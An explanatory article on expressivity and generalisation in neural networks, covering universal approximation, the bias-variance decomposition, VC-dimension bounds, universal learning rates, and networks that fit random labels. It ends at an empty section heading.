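# Expressivity and generalisation in neural networks

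## What expressivity and generalisation mean

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. An input, such as the pixels of an image, passes through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to the result. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples.

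The expressivity of a neural network is the range of functions it can represent with some setting of its weights. A network generalises if it does well on data from outside its training set. Networks with far more weights than training examples often generalise well, and a good part of deep learning theory is an attempt to explain why. Statisticians had long expected more expressive models to do worse on new data, because such models can also fit chance patterns in their training data.

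### Training error, expected error and a small example

Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, gives the standard set-up. An unknown source produces pairs of an input x and an answer y. The learner receives a sample of m such pairs, together with a hypothesis class, which is the set of all functions the model can represent. It returns one function h from that class. A loss function ℓ measures how far a prediction lies from the answer. The training error averages the loss over the sample, and the expected error averages it over all the fresh pairs the source could produce:

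R̂(h) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)  (training error)

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)]  (expected error)

The generalisation gap, R(h) − R̂(h), is the expected error minus the training error. Nobody can compute the expected error, because the source of the data is unknown, so people estimate it on examples they kept out of training and call the estimate the test error. A model with a small gap can still be bad. For example, a function that outputs the same number for every input has almost no gap but is usually useless.

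Reed and Marks (1999), in the neural network textbook *Neural Smithing*, illustrate underfitting and overfitting by fitting a curve to points. Their model is a sum of M evenly spaced bell-shaped bumps, which get narrower as M grows, and fitting means choosing the heights of the bumps. With M = 3 the curve is too stiff to follow the points, and with M = 5 it follows them reasonably well. With M = 30 it can bend towards every point and may be overfitting, meaning that some other function would have a higher training error but a lower expected error. Reed and Marks also plotted error on new data against M, averaging 200 trials for each value. For a given number of training points, the error was generally lowest at some intermediate M. The points alone can't show which curve is right, and Reed and Marks caution that if the data are free of noise and the true function is as wiggly as the 30-bump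 curve, then that curve is the right one and the 5-bump curve is underfitting.

A model interpolates when it fits the training data exactly, including the noise. It is overparameterised when it has more parameters than an exact fit needs. For instance, a polynomial of degree 15 has 16 coefficients, so infinitely many such polynomials pass through ten given points. They all have zero training error but can differ greatly between the points. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it return one of them rather than another.

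Regularisation can supply such a bias by changing training to favour some functions over others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, adds to the training error of a polynomial the penalty Σ γʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. The penalty is therefore heavier on high powers of x than on low ones. If the data lie on a straight line, the exact fit with the smallest penalty is that line, although the model can represent far more complex functions. In Wilson's tests on three problems of varying complexity, an order-15 polynomial with the penalty did as well as or better than order-2 and order-15 polynomials without it, across training sets of different sizes. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias because it rules no function out, whereas limiting the polynomial to order 2 is a hard restriction that remains however much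 data is available.

### Three senses of expressivity

Researchers use "expressivity" for at least three different abilities, and a result about one of them need not carry over to the others.

**Approximating any continuous function.** A family of networks is a universal approximator if, for every continuous function on a closed and bounded region and every tolerance ε > 0, some network in the family stays within ε of that function throughout the region. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) states the classical theorem that networks with one hidden layer have this property if the layer can be as wide as necessary and the activation function is continuous and not a polynomial.

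The idea of the proof is easiest to follow with a single input between 0 and 1 and a target function g whose slope never exceeds ρ. Cut the interval into pieces of length ε/ρ. At each cut, place a unit that switches from 0 to 1 when the input passes it, and give that unit an output weight equal to the change in g since the previous cut. The changes add up to the value of g at the last cut the input has passed, and g cannot have moved by more than ε since then. About ρ/ε units are enough. (Smooth activation functions can imitate the switches.)

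With more inputs, the same recipe needs a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) note in *Mathematics of Data Science* that 100 points cover an interval of length 1 at a spacing of 0.01, while a five-dimensional cube at the same spacing takes 10¹⁰. Chong (2020) proved in *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* that on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ hidden units suffice for a general continuous function of d inputs. *Optimal approximation using complex-valued neural networks* (2023) proves that exponential growth with d is unavoidable for smooth functions in general, assuming that the weights vary continuously with the target.

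Some target functions can be approximated with far fewer hidden units. By Chong's count, a polynomial of degree 2 in ten inputs needs only 66, however small the tolerance. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (2014) shows that the exponential dependence also disappears when the target varies only along a few input directions. The number of units needed therefore depends on the function, and the theorem covers all continuous functions, including those of no practical interest.

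The counts above have an exception. Cheng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity*, proved that with a specially designed activation function, d + 1 hidden units are enough to approximate any continuous function of d ≥ 2 inputs to within any tolerance ε. The network needs so few units because it stores nearly everything about the target in the digits of one weight, an enormous integer. For targets of bounded slope, that integer takes on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ bits, and no other encoding can do substantially better in the worst case.

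Universal approximation guarantees that good weights exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find them or determine how the network behaves outside the chosen region. As Neal points out, the theorem concerns how close the best function in the class comes to the truth, not how close the learned function comes to that best one. Universal approximation is also not unique to neural networks. Polynomials are universal approximators too, as the forum essay *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* notes, and Weierstrass proved this in 1885.

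**Fitting any labels on a finite sample.** *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) defines finite sample expressivity as the ability of a network of fixed size to reproduce any labels on any N distinct inputs, with weights chosen to suit those inputs and labels. (VC dimension, a related measure of capacity, requires this for only one well-chosen set of inputs.) The paper studies networks with the ReLU activation, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network can fit any N numbers with N hidden units in a single layer, or with about 2√N units in each of two hidden layers.

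These sizes are small by practical standards. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has about a million images in a thousand classes. Yun and colleagues' result implies that a network with three hidden layers of 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units could fit any labelling of those images, including a meaningless one. The result does not constrain what the network computes between the training points, so Yun and colleagues set generalisation aside as a separate matter.

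**Telling inputs apart.** Some authors call a model expressive if it can give different outputs to different inputs. This usage is common for graph neural networks, which take graphs as input, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. *Rademacher Meets Colors* (2025), for example, ties the expressivity of these models to how finely they sort their inputs into groups. If a model gives two molecules the same output under every setting of its weights, no training can teach it to label them differently. A model that can separate them may still label them incorrectly.

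*A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* (2026) connects this ability to approximation through the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. Suppose a set of continuous functions on a closed and bounded region contains the constants and is closed under addition and multiplication. If for any two points some function in the set takes different values on them, the set can approximate every continuous function on the region. Functions whose graphs are straight lines can take different values at any two numbers, but they are not closed under multiplication, and they cannot approximate a parabola or fit arbitrary values at three points.

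### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

The belief that expressivity harms generalisation owes much to a piece of algebra. Suppose that y equals f(x) plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ², and that the loss is the squared error. Different training samples S lead the learner to different functions h_S. Write h̄(x) for the average of their predictions at x. Then the error at x, averaged over training samples and noise, is

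E[(h_S(x) − y)²] = (h̄(x) − f(x))² + E[(h_S(x) − h̄(x))²] + σ²

This follows from writing h_S(x) − y as (h_S(x) − h̄(x)) + (h̄(x) − f(x)) + (f(x) − y), squaring it and taking the average. The cross terms vanish because the first and last brackets average to zero and the noise in a new answer is independent of the training sample. The first term on the right of the equation is the squared bias, the error that remains even after averaging over many training sets. The second is the variance, which measures how much predictions shift from one training set to another. The third comes from the noise in the answers, which no learner can remove.

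In Reed and Marks's example, three bumps give nearly the same poor curve for every sample, so the bias is high and the variance low. Thirty bumps can follow each sample closely, so if the points are noisy, the curve changes with every new sample. In the textbook plot of both terms against model size, bias falls quickly at first and then levels off while variance keeps climbing, so their sum forms a U with the best model at the bottom. This U-shape is well supported for some methods. Neal cites a calculation showing that, for linear regression on fixed inputs, variance grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as long as the data determine those parameters uniquely. Experiments with other methods, including nearest neighbours and decision trees, gave the same U.

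The evidence for a trade-off between bias and variance was weaker for neural networks from the start. The idea dates back to at least 1952 in statistics, but Stuart Geman and colleagues made it famous in machine learning in 1992, with the claim that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". They tested it on handwritten digits. Nearest neighbours and kernel regression (which predicts from a weighted average of nearby examples) behaved as expected. In the neural networks, however, variance fell again at the largest sizes, which they attributed to trouble with convergence and perhaps to stopping training early. Neal reads the same plots as evidence against the claim, which seems the more natural reading.

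The formula divides the error into parts at one model size, but it does not constrain how those parts change as the model grows. Bias and variance can fall together, because lower bias would force higher variance only if the total error were fixed. Wilson therefore calls "trade-off" a misnomer. The U-shaped test error curve is an observation about certain models trained in certain ways. Test error can also fall a second time past the point of interpolation, a pattern known as double descent.

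### Expressivity alone does not fix generalisation

A small example shows why. There are eight possible three-bit inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each input. The class of all these functions is as expressive as a class on these inputs can be. If the training set contains five of the eight inputs with their correct answers, exactly eight functions fit it, one for each way of filling in the three missing answers.

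A learning rule that picks one of the eight functions at random will get half of the missing answers wrong on average. Suppose the rule instead picks the fitting function that depends on the fewest bits. If the correct answer is the first bit, this rule gets everything right, because constants and other single-bit functions agree with the first bit on at most four inputs and so cannot fit all five known answers. If the correct answer is 1 whenever an odd number of bits are 1, all eight fitting functions depend on all three bits, so the rule does not narrow the choice and does no better than chance.

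The error on new inputs went from a half to zero and back, while the class of functions stayed the same. Expressivity depends only on the class, whereas generalisation also depends on the learning rule and the data. A more expressive class does contain more functions that fit the training data but fail on new inputs. With ten-bit inputs and 100 training examples, 2⁹²⁴ functions fit the data perfectly, and nearly all of them are useless on the remaining inputs. Training could therefore return a bad function, but concluding that it will requires a further assumption about how training chooses among the functions that fit.

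Reed and Marks nearly stated that premise in 1999, when they wrote that an overly complex system is unlikely to find the best of its many possible fits unless something else constrains it. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) consider it clear that deep networks are expressive enough. The difficulty, in their view, is how a good function gets selected from such a large class. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no single learning strategy generalises on completely arbitrary data, so successful generalisation must also depend on structure in the data.

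Researchers disagree even about the role of the training procedure. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes two experiments that compared gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the error, with drawing weights at random until a draw fits the data. Random drawing generalised about as well as gradient descent in one experiment and worse in the other.

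## How VC-dimension bounds link expressivity to generalisation

In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed how to bound the generalisation gap without knowing how training chooses a function. Their bound covers every function in the hypothesis class at once, so it holds whichever one the learner returns. Its strength depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way.

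The guarantee applies to classification with two labels, 0 and 1. The training error R̂(h) is then the fraction of the m training examples that h misclassifies, and the expected error R(h) is the probability that h misclassifies a new example. All examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

There are 2ᵏ ways to label k points with 0s and 1s. A class of functions shatters the points if, for each labelling, some function in the class produces it. The VC dimension of the class, d, is the size of the largest set it shatters. If the class shatters arbitrarily large sets, its VC dimension is infinite.

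Straight lines in the plane define a class of functions, each of which labels the points on one side of a line 1 and the points on the other side 0. This class shatters three points at the corners of a triangle, because lines can produce all eight labellings. If all three labels agree, a line that passes outside the triangle produces that labelling. If one label differs from the other two, a line can cut off that corner. The class can't shatter three points in a row, because no line separates the middle point from both outer ones, but the definition requires only one shattered set of each size.

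For any four points, there is a split that no line can make. If one point lies inside the triangle that the other three form, or on its edge, no line can separate it from all three. Otherwise the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, and no line can put two opposite corners on one side and the other two on the other side, because the diagonals cross. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3. VC dimension often rises with the number of parameters, although some families with a single parameter have infinite VC dimension.

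### From one function to a whole class

**One fixed function.** Suppose someone picks h before seeing any data. Each training example is then like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability R(h). Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed fraction of wrong answers is far from that probability:

P(|R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

With 1,000 examples, the two errors differ by at most 0.043 with a probability of at least 95%.

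A trained model is different because the learner picks h after seeing the data. If someone tosses 1,000 fair coins ten times each, there is a 62% chance that at least one comes up heads every time. Similarly, a learner that searches through many functions can find one that fits the sample by luck.

**Finitely many functions.** The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound. For a class of N functions it gives

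P(some h in the class has |R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε) ≤ 2N exp(−2mε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a gap of at most

ε = √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

With 1,000 examples and a million functions, the bound is 0.094 at 95% confidence. This is little more than twice the bound for one function, because the bound depends on the number of functions only through its logarithm. Uniform convergence means that training error is close to expected error for all functions in a class at once.

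The union bound over functions is useless for a class with infinitely many functions, such as the lines in the plane. Many of these lines label the sample identically, so Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted labellings instead of functions. The growth function Π(m) is the largest number of different labellings that a class can produce on m points.

Counting labellings raises a difficulty, since two functions that agree on the whole sample may still have different expected errors. The proof gets around it with an imaginary second sample of m fresh examples. If a function's training error is more than ε away from its expected error, its error on the second sample will probably lie near the expected error, and so at least ε/2 away from the training error. The two samples together contain 2m points, on which the class can produce at most Π(2m) labellings. For any one labelling, a large difference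 between the two halves is unlikely, because chance alone decides which examples land in which half. A union bound over the labellings then gives

P(some h in the class has |R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε) ≤ 4 Π(2m) exp(−mε²/8)

If the class can produce all 2²ᵐ labellings, the right-hand side grows with m and the inequality is vacuous. It becomes useful when the growth function is much smaller than 2²ᵐ.

**The Sauer–Shelah lemma.** A finite VC dimension keeps the growth function small. For a class of VC dimension d and any m ≥ d,

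Π(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d) ≤ (em/d)ᵈ

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. The growth function may double with each new point up to m = d, but after that it grows only like a power of m. For lines in the plane, the lemma allows at most 176 of the 1,024 labellings of ten points (the true maximum is 92). On 100 points it allows fewer than 170,000 out of about 10³⁰.

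The lemma follows from the fact that any collection of N labellings of the same points shatters at least N subsets of those points, counting the empty set. We can prove this by induction on the number of points. We split the collection into two groups by the label of the first point, and assume that the fact holds for each group on the remaining points. The whole collection shatters every subset that either group shatters. If both groups shatter a subset, the collection also shatters that subset with the first point added. So the collection shatters at least as many subsets as the two groups do in total, which is at least N. A class of VC dimension d shatters no subset with more than d points, so the number of labellings it can produce is at most the number of subsets with at most d points, which is the sum in the lemma.

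**The result.** Putting the lemma into the inequality and solving for ε gives a gap of at most

ε = √(8 (d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ)) / m)

for every function in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. A more careful proof removes the first logarithm. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, states the sharper form, C√((d + ln(1/δ))/m) for some constant C. The gap is thus at most of order √(d/m), and a class with four times the VC dimension needs about four times as many examples for the same guarantee.

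Uniform convergence also justifies a way of learning. Empirical risk minimisation means returning a function ĥ with the lowest training error in the class. Let h* be the function with the lowest expected error. Then

R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ R̂(h*) + ε ≤ R(h*) + 2ε

The first and last steps use uniform convergence, and the middle one holds because ĥ minimises training error over the class. The true error of ĥ is therefore within 2ε of that of the best function in the class.

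### The VC dimension of neural networks

To apply the bound to a neural network, one needs to know its VC dimension. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, came close to settling this for ReLU and other activation functions made of straight pieces. Let d(W, L) be the largest VC dimension of any such network with W weights and L layers. They proved that, for some constants c and C,

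c · WL log(W/L) ≤ d(W, L) ≤ C · WL log W

The lower bound comes from a network that works as a lookup table. Its first layer stores n numbers as weights, each with k binary digits. An input names one of the numbers and a position, and the network outputs the digit at that position. Since the weights can hold any digits at all, the network shatters a set of nk inputs. The later layers only have to extract digits, and with more layers they can extract more of them from each number without a matching rise in the number of weights. This is why depth increases the VC dimension. (The network of Cheng and colleagues relied on a similar kind of storage in a single weight.)

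The upper bound comes from fixing a set of inputs and varying the weights. The space of weights splits into regions, and within each region the output on every input is a polynomial in the weights. A limited number of polynomials can produce only a limited number of patterns of positive and negative signs, which limits the growth function. Depth matters less if most of the weights are near the output, with few layers after them. It hardly matters when the units only switch between constant values, in which case the largest VC dimension is of order W log W.

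If a network with a million weights and ten layers is trained on 50,000 examples, and has about 333 inputs and 333 units in each of its nine hidden layers, the explicit upper bound from Bartlett and colleagues on its VC dimension is about 130 million. The true value may be much lower. But their lookup construction produces a network with a million weights and only eight layers whose VC dimension is at least 10.8 million, so no bound that covers all networks of this size can use a figure below 10.8 million.

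Even with d at 10.8 million, √(d/m) is about 15, which gives a bound on the gap of about 1,500% before including the constant C. Counting labellings directly tightens the bound to about 330%, because 100,000 points have at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ labellings. Error rates never exceed 100%, so both bounds are vacuous. Reducing √(d/m) to 0.1 would take more than a billion examples. By contrast, for lines in the plane, the explicit formula with the same 50,000 examples guarantees a gap of at most 8% at 95% confidence.

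### The fundamental theorem and no free lunch

The fundamental theorem of statistical learning shows that VC-dimension bounds are optimal, up to constant factors, among guarantees that hold for every data distribution. If such a bound is vacuous, a better proof of an equally general guarantee could improve it only by a constant factor.

The theorem uses a notion of learnability that computer scientists call PAC, for "probably approximately correct". A class is learnable in this sense if some method comes within ε of the best expected error in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the sample exceeds a certain size. That size may depend on the class, ε and δ, but not on the source of the data. According to the theorem, as Sterkenburg presents it, the following are equivalent for any class of functions with two labels:

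- the class has uniform convergence;
- the class is learnable;
- empirical risk minimisation learns the class;
- the class has finite VC dimension.

Quantitatively, the necessary sample size lies between two constant multiples of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², so a larger VC dimension d weakens the best possible guarantee.

The lower bound rests on a no-free-lunch argument. Suppose that a class shatters some set of 2m points and that the learner will receive m examples. Let the source draw points uniformly from this set, with each point's label fixed in advance by a fair coin toss. Because the class shatters the set, it contains a function that gets every label right. The learner, however, sees at most m of the points and has no information about the labels of the rest. It gets half of those wrong on average, so its expected error is at least a quarter. Since this is an average over all labellings, at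 least one labelling must give an expected error of at least a quarter. The argument applies to every learner, including gradient descent.

With noisy labels, minimising training error can also increase a learner's error at points it has seen. Sterkenburg (2026), in a sequel also titled *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, proves this for every class of infinite VC dimension. The source again draws from 2m points that the class shatters, but it labels each example according to some function h° with probability two thirds and wrongly otherwise. The function h° then has the lowest possible error, one third. In a large sample of m examples, about 61% are points that occur only once, and about a third of those carry a wrong label. Empirical risk minimisation fits these wrong labels, because the class can fit them all. As a result, it predicts the less likely label at about a tenth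 of the 2m points, which alone adds around three percentage points to its expected error.

### What the lower bounds leave open

The no-free-lunch argument shows that for every learner and sample size there is a data source on which the learner fails, if the class is expressive enough. That source need not resemble the one someone actually has. The proof assigns labels by coin toss, so the labels of seen points give no information about those of unseen points, whereas the labels of photographs are far more regular.

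Similarly, a failure of uniform convergence means only that, on some source, the class probably contains a function whose training error is far from its expected error. When the class can fit any labels on the sample, this function may have zero training error and still do badly on new data. A learner that accepts any perfect fit could return it, but a learner that prefers certain fits might never do so. In the three-bit example, the preference for functions of few bits kept the learner from returning such a function when the answer was the first bit.

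A large VC dimension means that any learner fails on some data distribution, and that on some distribution a learner can fit the training data and still fail. We can't predict from either fact how well a particular network will generalise from a particular data set. An upper bound of 1,500% on the gap between training and test error is compatible with an actual gap of 1%. In experiments in the early 1990s, David Cohn and Gerald Tesauro found that error can fall much faster with more data than the worst-case theory suggests.

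### Universal learning: fixing the source first

In the no-free-lunch proof, the bad source changes with the sample size, since a larger sample requires a larger shattered set. In practice, the source usually stays the same while people collect more data. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues therefore studied, in *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020), how fast the error falls when the source is fixed and the sample grows. They assumed data without noise, meaning that the class contains functions with expected error arbitrarily close to zero.

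Under that assumption, the classical theory puts the best achievable worst-case error at order d/m. For a class of infinite VC dimension, the worst-case error never approaches zero. In universal learning, a class has rate r(m) if a single learner satisfies, for every source without noise,

E[R(ĥ)] ≤ C · r(cm)

where the constants C and c may depend on the source. The classical definition requires the same constants for all sources. This apparently small change leads to a very different classification. Bousquet and colleagues proved that, for every class with at least three functions, the best rate is either exponential, e⁻ᵐ, or linear, 1/m, or else the class requires arbitrarily slow rates. In the last case some learner's error still tends to zero on every source, but no learner can promise any particular speed.

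A class can have infinite VC dimension and still be learned at an exponential rate. In one example, the inputs form separate blocks, with one point in the first block, two in the second, and so on. The class consists of every function that assigns label 1 to a subset (possibly empty) of a single block and label 0 to everything else. It shatters every block, and the blocks get larger without limit, so its VC dimension is infinite. For any sample size m, there is a source on a block of 2m points for which the learner's expected error is at least a quarter.

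Now fix a source whose positive examples all lie in block k. Let the learner answer 0 everywhere until it sees a positive example, and after that return any function on that block that fits the data. If positive examples have probability p, the chance of seeing none in m draws is (1 − p)ᵐ. Once one appears, only 2ᵏ functions remain. If ε is the smallest nonzero error among them, each wrong function survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. The expected error is therefore at most

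(1 − p)ᵐ + 2ᵏ(1 − ε)ᵐ

and this falls exponentially in m. A larger block makes the factor 2ᵏ larger and so delays the point at which the bound becomes useful, but for a fixed source k never changes.

The rate depends on how long an opponent can keep asking for labels that the earlier answers do not determine. A Littlestone tree is a plan for asking for the label of one input at a time, choosing each input according to the earlier answers, such that every possible run of answers agrees with some function in the class. If no such tree is infinite, the class has an exponential rate. For example, functions that switch from 0 to 1 at a threshold have VC dimension 1 whether the threshold can be any real number or must be a natural number, but the two classes have different rates. With real thresholds, the opponent can halve the interval of possible thresholds forever, and the best rate is 1/m.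 With natural-number thresholds, only finitely many remain possible once an answer is 1, and the rate is exponential. Arbitrarily slow rates arise when the opponent can continue forever even while asking for the labels of more and more inputs at a time.

The choice of learner matters more here than in the classical theory. In PAC learning, any method that minimises training error achieves nearly the best worst-case rate. Bousquet and colleagues found classes that can be learned at an exponential rate, but on which some learners that fit the training data perfectly are arbitrarily slow. Expressivity is the same for both kinds of learner, so their rates differ only because they choose different functions among those that fit the data.

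Universal rates also have a weakness, because their constants can be arbitrarily large. A network with a million 32-bit weights can compute at most 2^(32,000,000) functions, and every finite class has an exponential rate when the data are free of noise. But the simple argument for that rate, a union bound over all the functions, needs about 2.2 billion examples to rule out functions with an error above 1%. The network therefore has an exponential rate that is no help at 50,000 examples. Fixing the source doesn't always improve the rate either. For every finite VC dimension d, András Antos and Gábor Lugosi (1998, cited by Bousquet and colleagues) constructed classes on which any learner has, for some fixed source, an error of nearly d/(2m) at infinitely many sample sizes m.

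Later work has extended the theory to noisy data, which is closer to most practical problems. In *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, Hanneke and Xu (2025) studied how fast empirical risk minimisation approaches the best error in the class, and again found three cases: exponential, faster than 1/√m, and arbitrarily slow. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) determines the best rates any learner can achieve with noisy labels. Researchers have also extended the approach to problems with many labels, online learning and language generation, according to the literature survey in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with $Q$-Aggregation* (2026).

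### A qualified case for Occam's razor

Sterkenburg, a philosopher of science, argues that there is reason to prefer a less expressive class even if a large VC dimension doesn't predict failure. His argument is probably the strongest case for the classical view because it doesn't depend on the claim that expressive models must overfit. He treats the fundamental theorem as a statement about means and ends. Someone who wants assurance in advance that training error will reflect expected error, and that the learner will find nearly the best function in the class, needs a class of finite VC dimension. A smaller dimension gives stronger assurance, so he concludes that one should keep the class as simple as one's knowledge of the problem allows.

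Without the final condition, the advice would lead to a class with a single function, which has VC dimension 0 and leaves nothing to learn. The expected error of the learned function is the error of the best function in the class plus the amount by which the learned function does worse than that best function. The VC bound limits only the second part. A class that is too simple for the problem may contain no good function, and people have to use what they know about the problem to avoid choosing such a class.

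In this argument, simplicity is a property of a class of functions, not of the individual functions in it. A class of ten extremely complicated functions has a small VC dimension, and the guarantee covers it as well as it covers a class of ten simple ones. Sterkenburg sees this as an advantage, because how simple a single function appears depends on the language used to describe it, while the VC dimension of a class does not. Because the theorem is about classes, it doesn't directly support the more familiar advice to choose the simplest function that fits the data.

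The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected in the late 1990s that no-free-lunch results defeat any general argument for simplicity. For every problem on which a simpler model is more accurate, there is another on which it is less accurate. Sterkenburg accepts this but replies that his justification is relative to the chosen class. The guarantee compares the learned function with the best one in that class and doesn't imply that the truth is simple. This reply seems right to the extent that people have some knowledge to guide their choice of class, and the advice to prefer simplicity is less useful when they have little.

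Sterkenburg points out that a class with uniform convergence makes training error informative. If the class suits the problem badly, the training error will probably be high, and one can start again with another class. If a network can fit any labels, its training error can be zero whether or not its class suits the problem. But practitioners can test a trained network on examples they kept aside. Training didn't use those examples, so the network is one fixed function with respect to them, and Hoeffding's inequality applies however expressive its class is. With 10,000 test examples, the test error lies within 0.014 of the expected error with a probability of at least 95%. Testing this way uses some data and comes only after training, so it can't replace a guarantee about which class to train. It does remove much of the need for a small VC dimension as a check on the finished model.

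The preference for small classes once shaped the design of neural networks. Sterkenburg cites a 1989 paper in which Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced convolutional networks for reading handwritten digits. They recommended using as few free parameters as possible without reducing the network's computing power too much, partly because this lowers the VC dimension. Designers of modern networks usually start from rich, generic classes instead, and Sterkenburg grants that the advice to keep the class simple may no longer be relevant to them. His sequel defends a weaker rule, which allows a very large class but trades fit against the VC dimension of nested parts of it. He leaves open whether even this rule still holds, given the success of extremely expressive models trained without any regularisation.

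## Networks that fit random labels and the limits of class-wide bounds

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained the same image networks on correct labels and on random ones. This tested whether gradient descent reaches only a small part of a network's hypothesis class, so that classical bounds applied to that part could explain generalisation.

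### The random-label experiment

Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Zhang and colleagues trained small versions of two well-known convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two plain networks with one and three hidden layers of 512 units. Then they replaced every training label with a random class and trained again with the same settings. The accuracies below come from runs without explicit regularisation and can be compared with the 10% expected from random guessing.

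| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All four networks also fitted the true labels perfectly. For Inception, the gap between training and test accuracy was therefore about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones, even though the network and training method were the same. Fitting the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor.

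Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on partly corrupted labels, replacing each label with a random class with probability p. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, and their test error rose steadily with p towards 90%. This shows that the networks memorised the wrong labels but still learned something from the correct ones. They also fitted images of pure noise, and did so sooner than real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same class do.

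On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without retuning. With weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random units during training), it still fitted 91% of the random labels. On the true labels, removing all explicit regularisation lowered test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. Weight decay did, however, prevent the small AlexNet from fitting random labels.

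### Why 2n + d weights are enough

Zhang and colleagues also gave a short proof that n ReLU units in a single hidden layer can fit any n numbers. For distinct points with d coordinates each, their network needs only 2n + d weights. It computes

c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(a·x − bⱼ, 0)

where a is a direction with d coordinates, shared by all n hidden units, and each unit j has its own threshold bⱼ and output weight wⱼ.

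The points can be numbered in order along a direction a on which they all have different positions. Each unit has its threshold just below one point, so that b₁ < a·x₁ < b₂ < a·x₂ and so on. The first point then activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and the last activates all of them. The output weights can therefore be set one at a time. The weight w₁ gives the first point its label, and each later weight corrects the output at its own point without affecting the earlier points.

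Suppose three points have positions 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are 1, 0 and 1. The first point requires 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2. The second requires 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6, and the third then gives w₃ = 10. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which Zhang and colleagues cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, the construction needs 102,352 weights. The smallest network in their experiment had almost twelve times as many.

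### Rademacher complexity

The experiment closely resembles the definition of a standard measure of capacity. Take the inputs x₁, …, xₘ of a sample, and toss a fair coin for each to get a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1. For functions with outputs of +1 and −1, the Rademacher complexity of a class is

Rad = E[ max over h of (1/m) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

where the average runs over the coin tosses. The sum is 1 if h matches all the random labels and about 0 if h does no better than chance. A class with a single function has Rademacher complexity 0. If the class consists of the two constant functions, the value for 50,000 inputs is about 0.004. If the class can fit every labelling of the inputs, the value is 1, the maximum.

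The proof that Rademacher complexity bounds the generalisation gap uses an imaginary second sample, as Vapnik and Chervonenkis's proof does. Swapping the i-th example of the real sample with its counterpart reverses the sign of that example's contribution to the difference in error between the two samples. Both examples come from the same source, so the swap makes no difference on average, and a coin toss can decide whether to make it. The coin tosses become the random labels σᵢ. For two-label classification, the largest value of R(h) − R̂(h) in the class, averaged over samples, is therefore at most the average Rademacher complexity.

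Unlike the VC dimension, which depends on the worst possible set of inputs, Rademacher complexity depends on the inputs that the source actually produces. It could therefore have been small for photographs even though the VC dimension was huge. But networks that fit random labels on those photographs almost perfectly have a Rademacher complexity close to 1, and the bound then allows a gap of 100%. (Zhang and colleagues used ten classes, but the same reasoning applies to two.)

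Another classical approach, uniform stability, fails for a related reason. A learner is uniformly stable if, for every training set, removing one example changes its loss on any example only slightly. Suppose a network fits random labels in ten classes. Its error on a training image is zero, but if someone removes that image before training, the network gets its label wrong 90% of the time because the label is random. Any learner that fits random labels is therefore unstable on some training sets, even if it is stable on correctly labelled photographs.

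### What was new in the result

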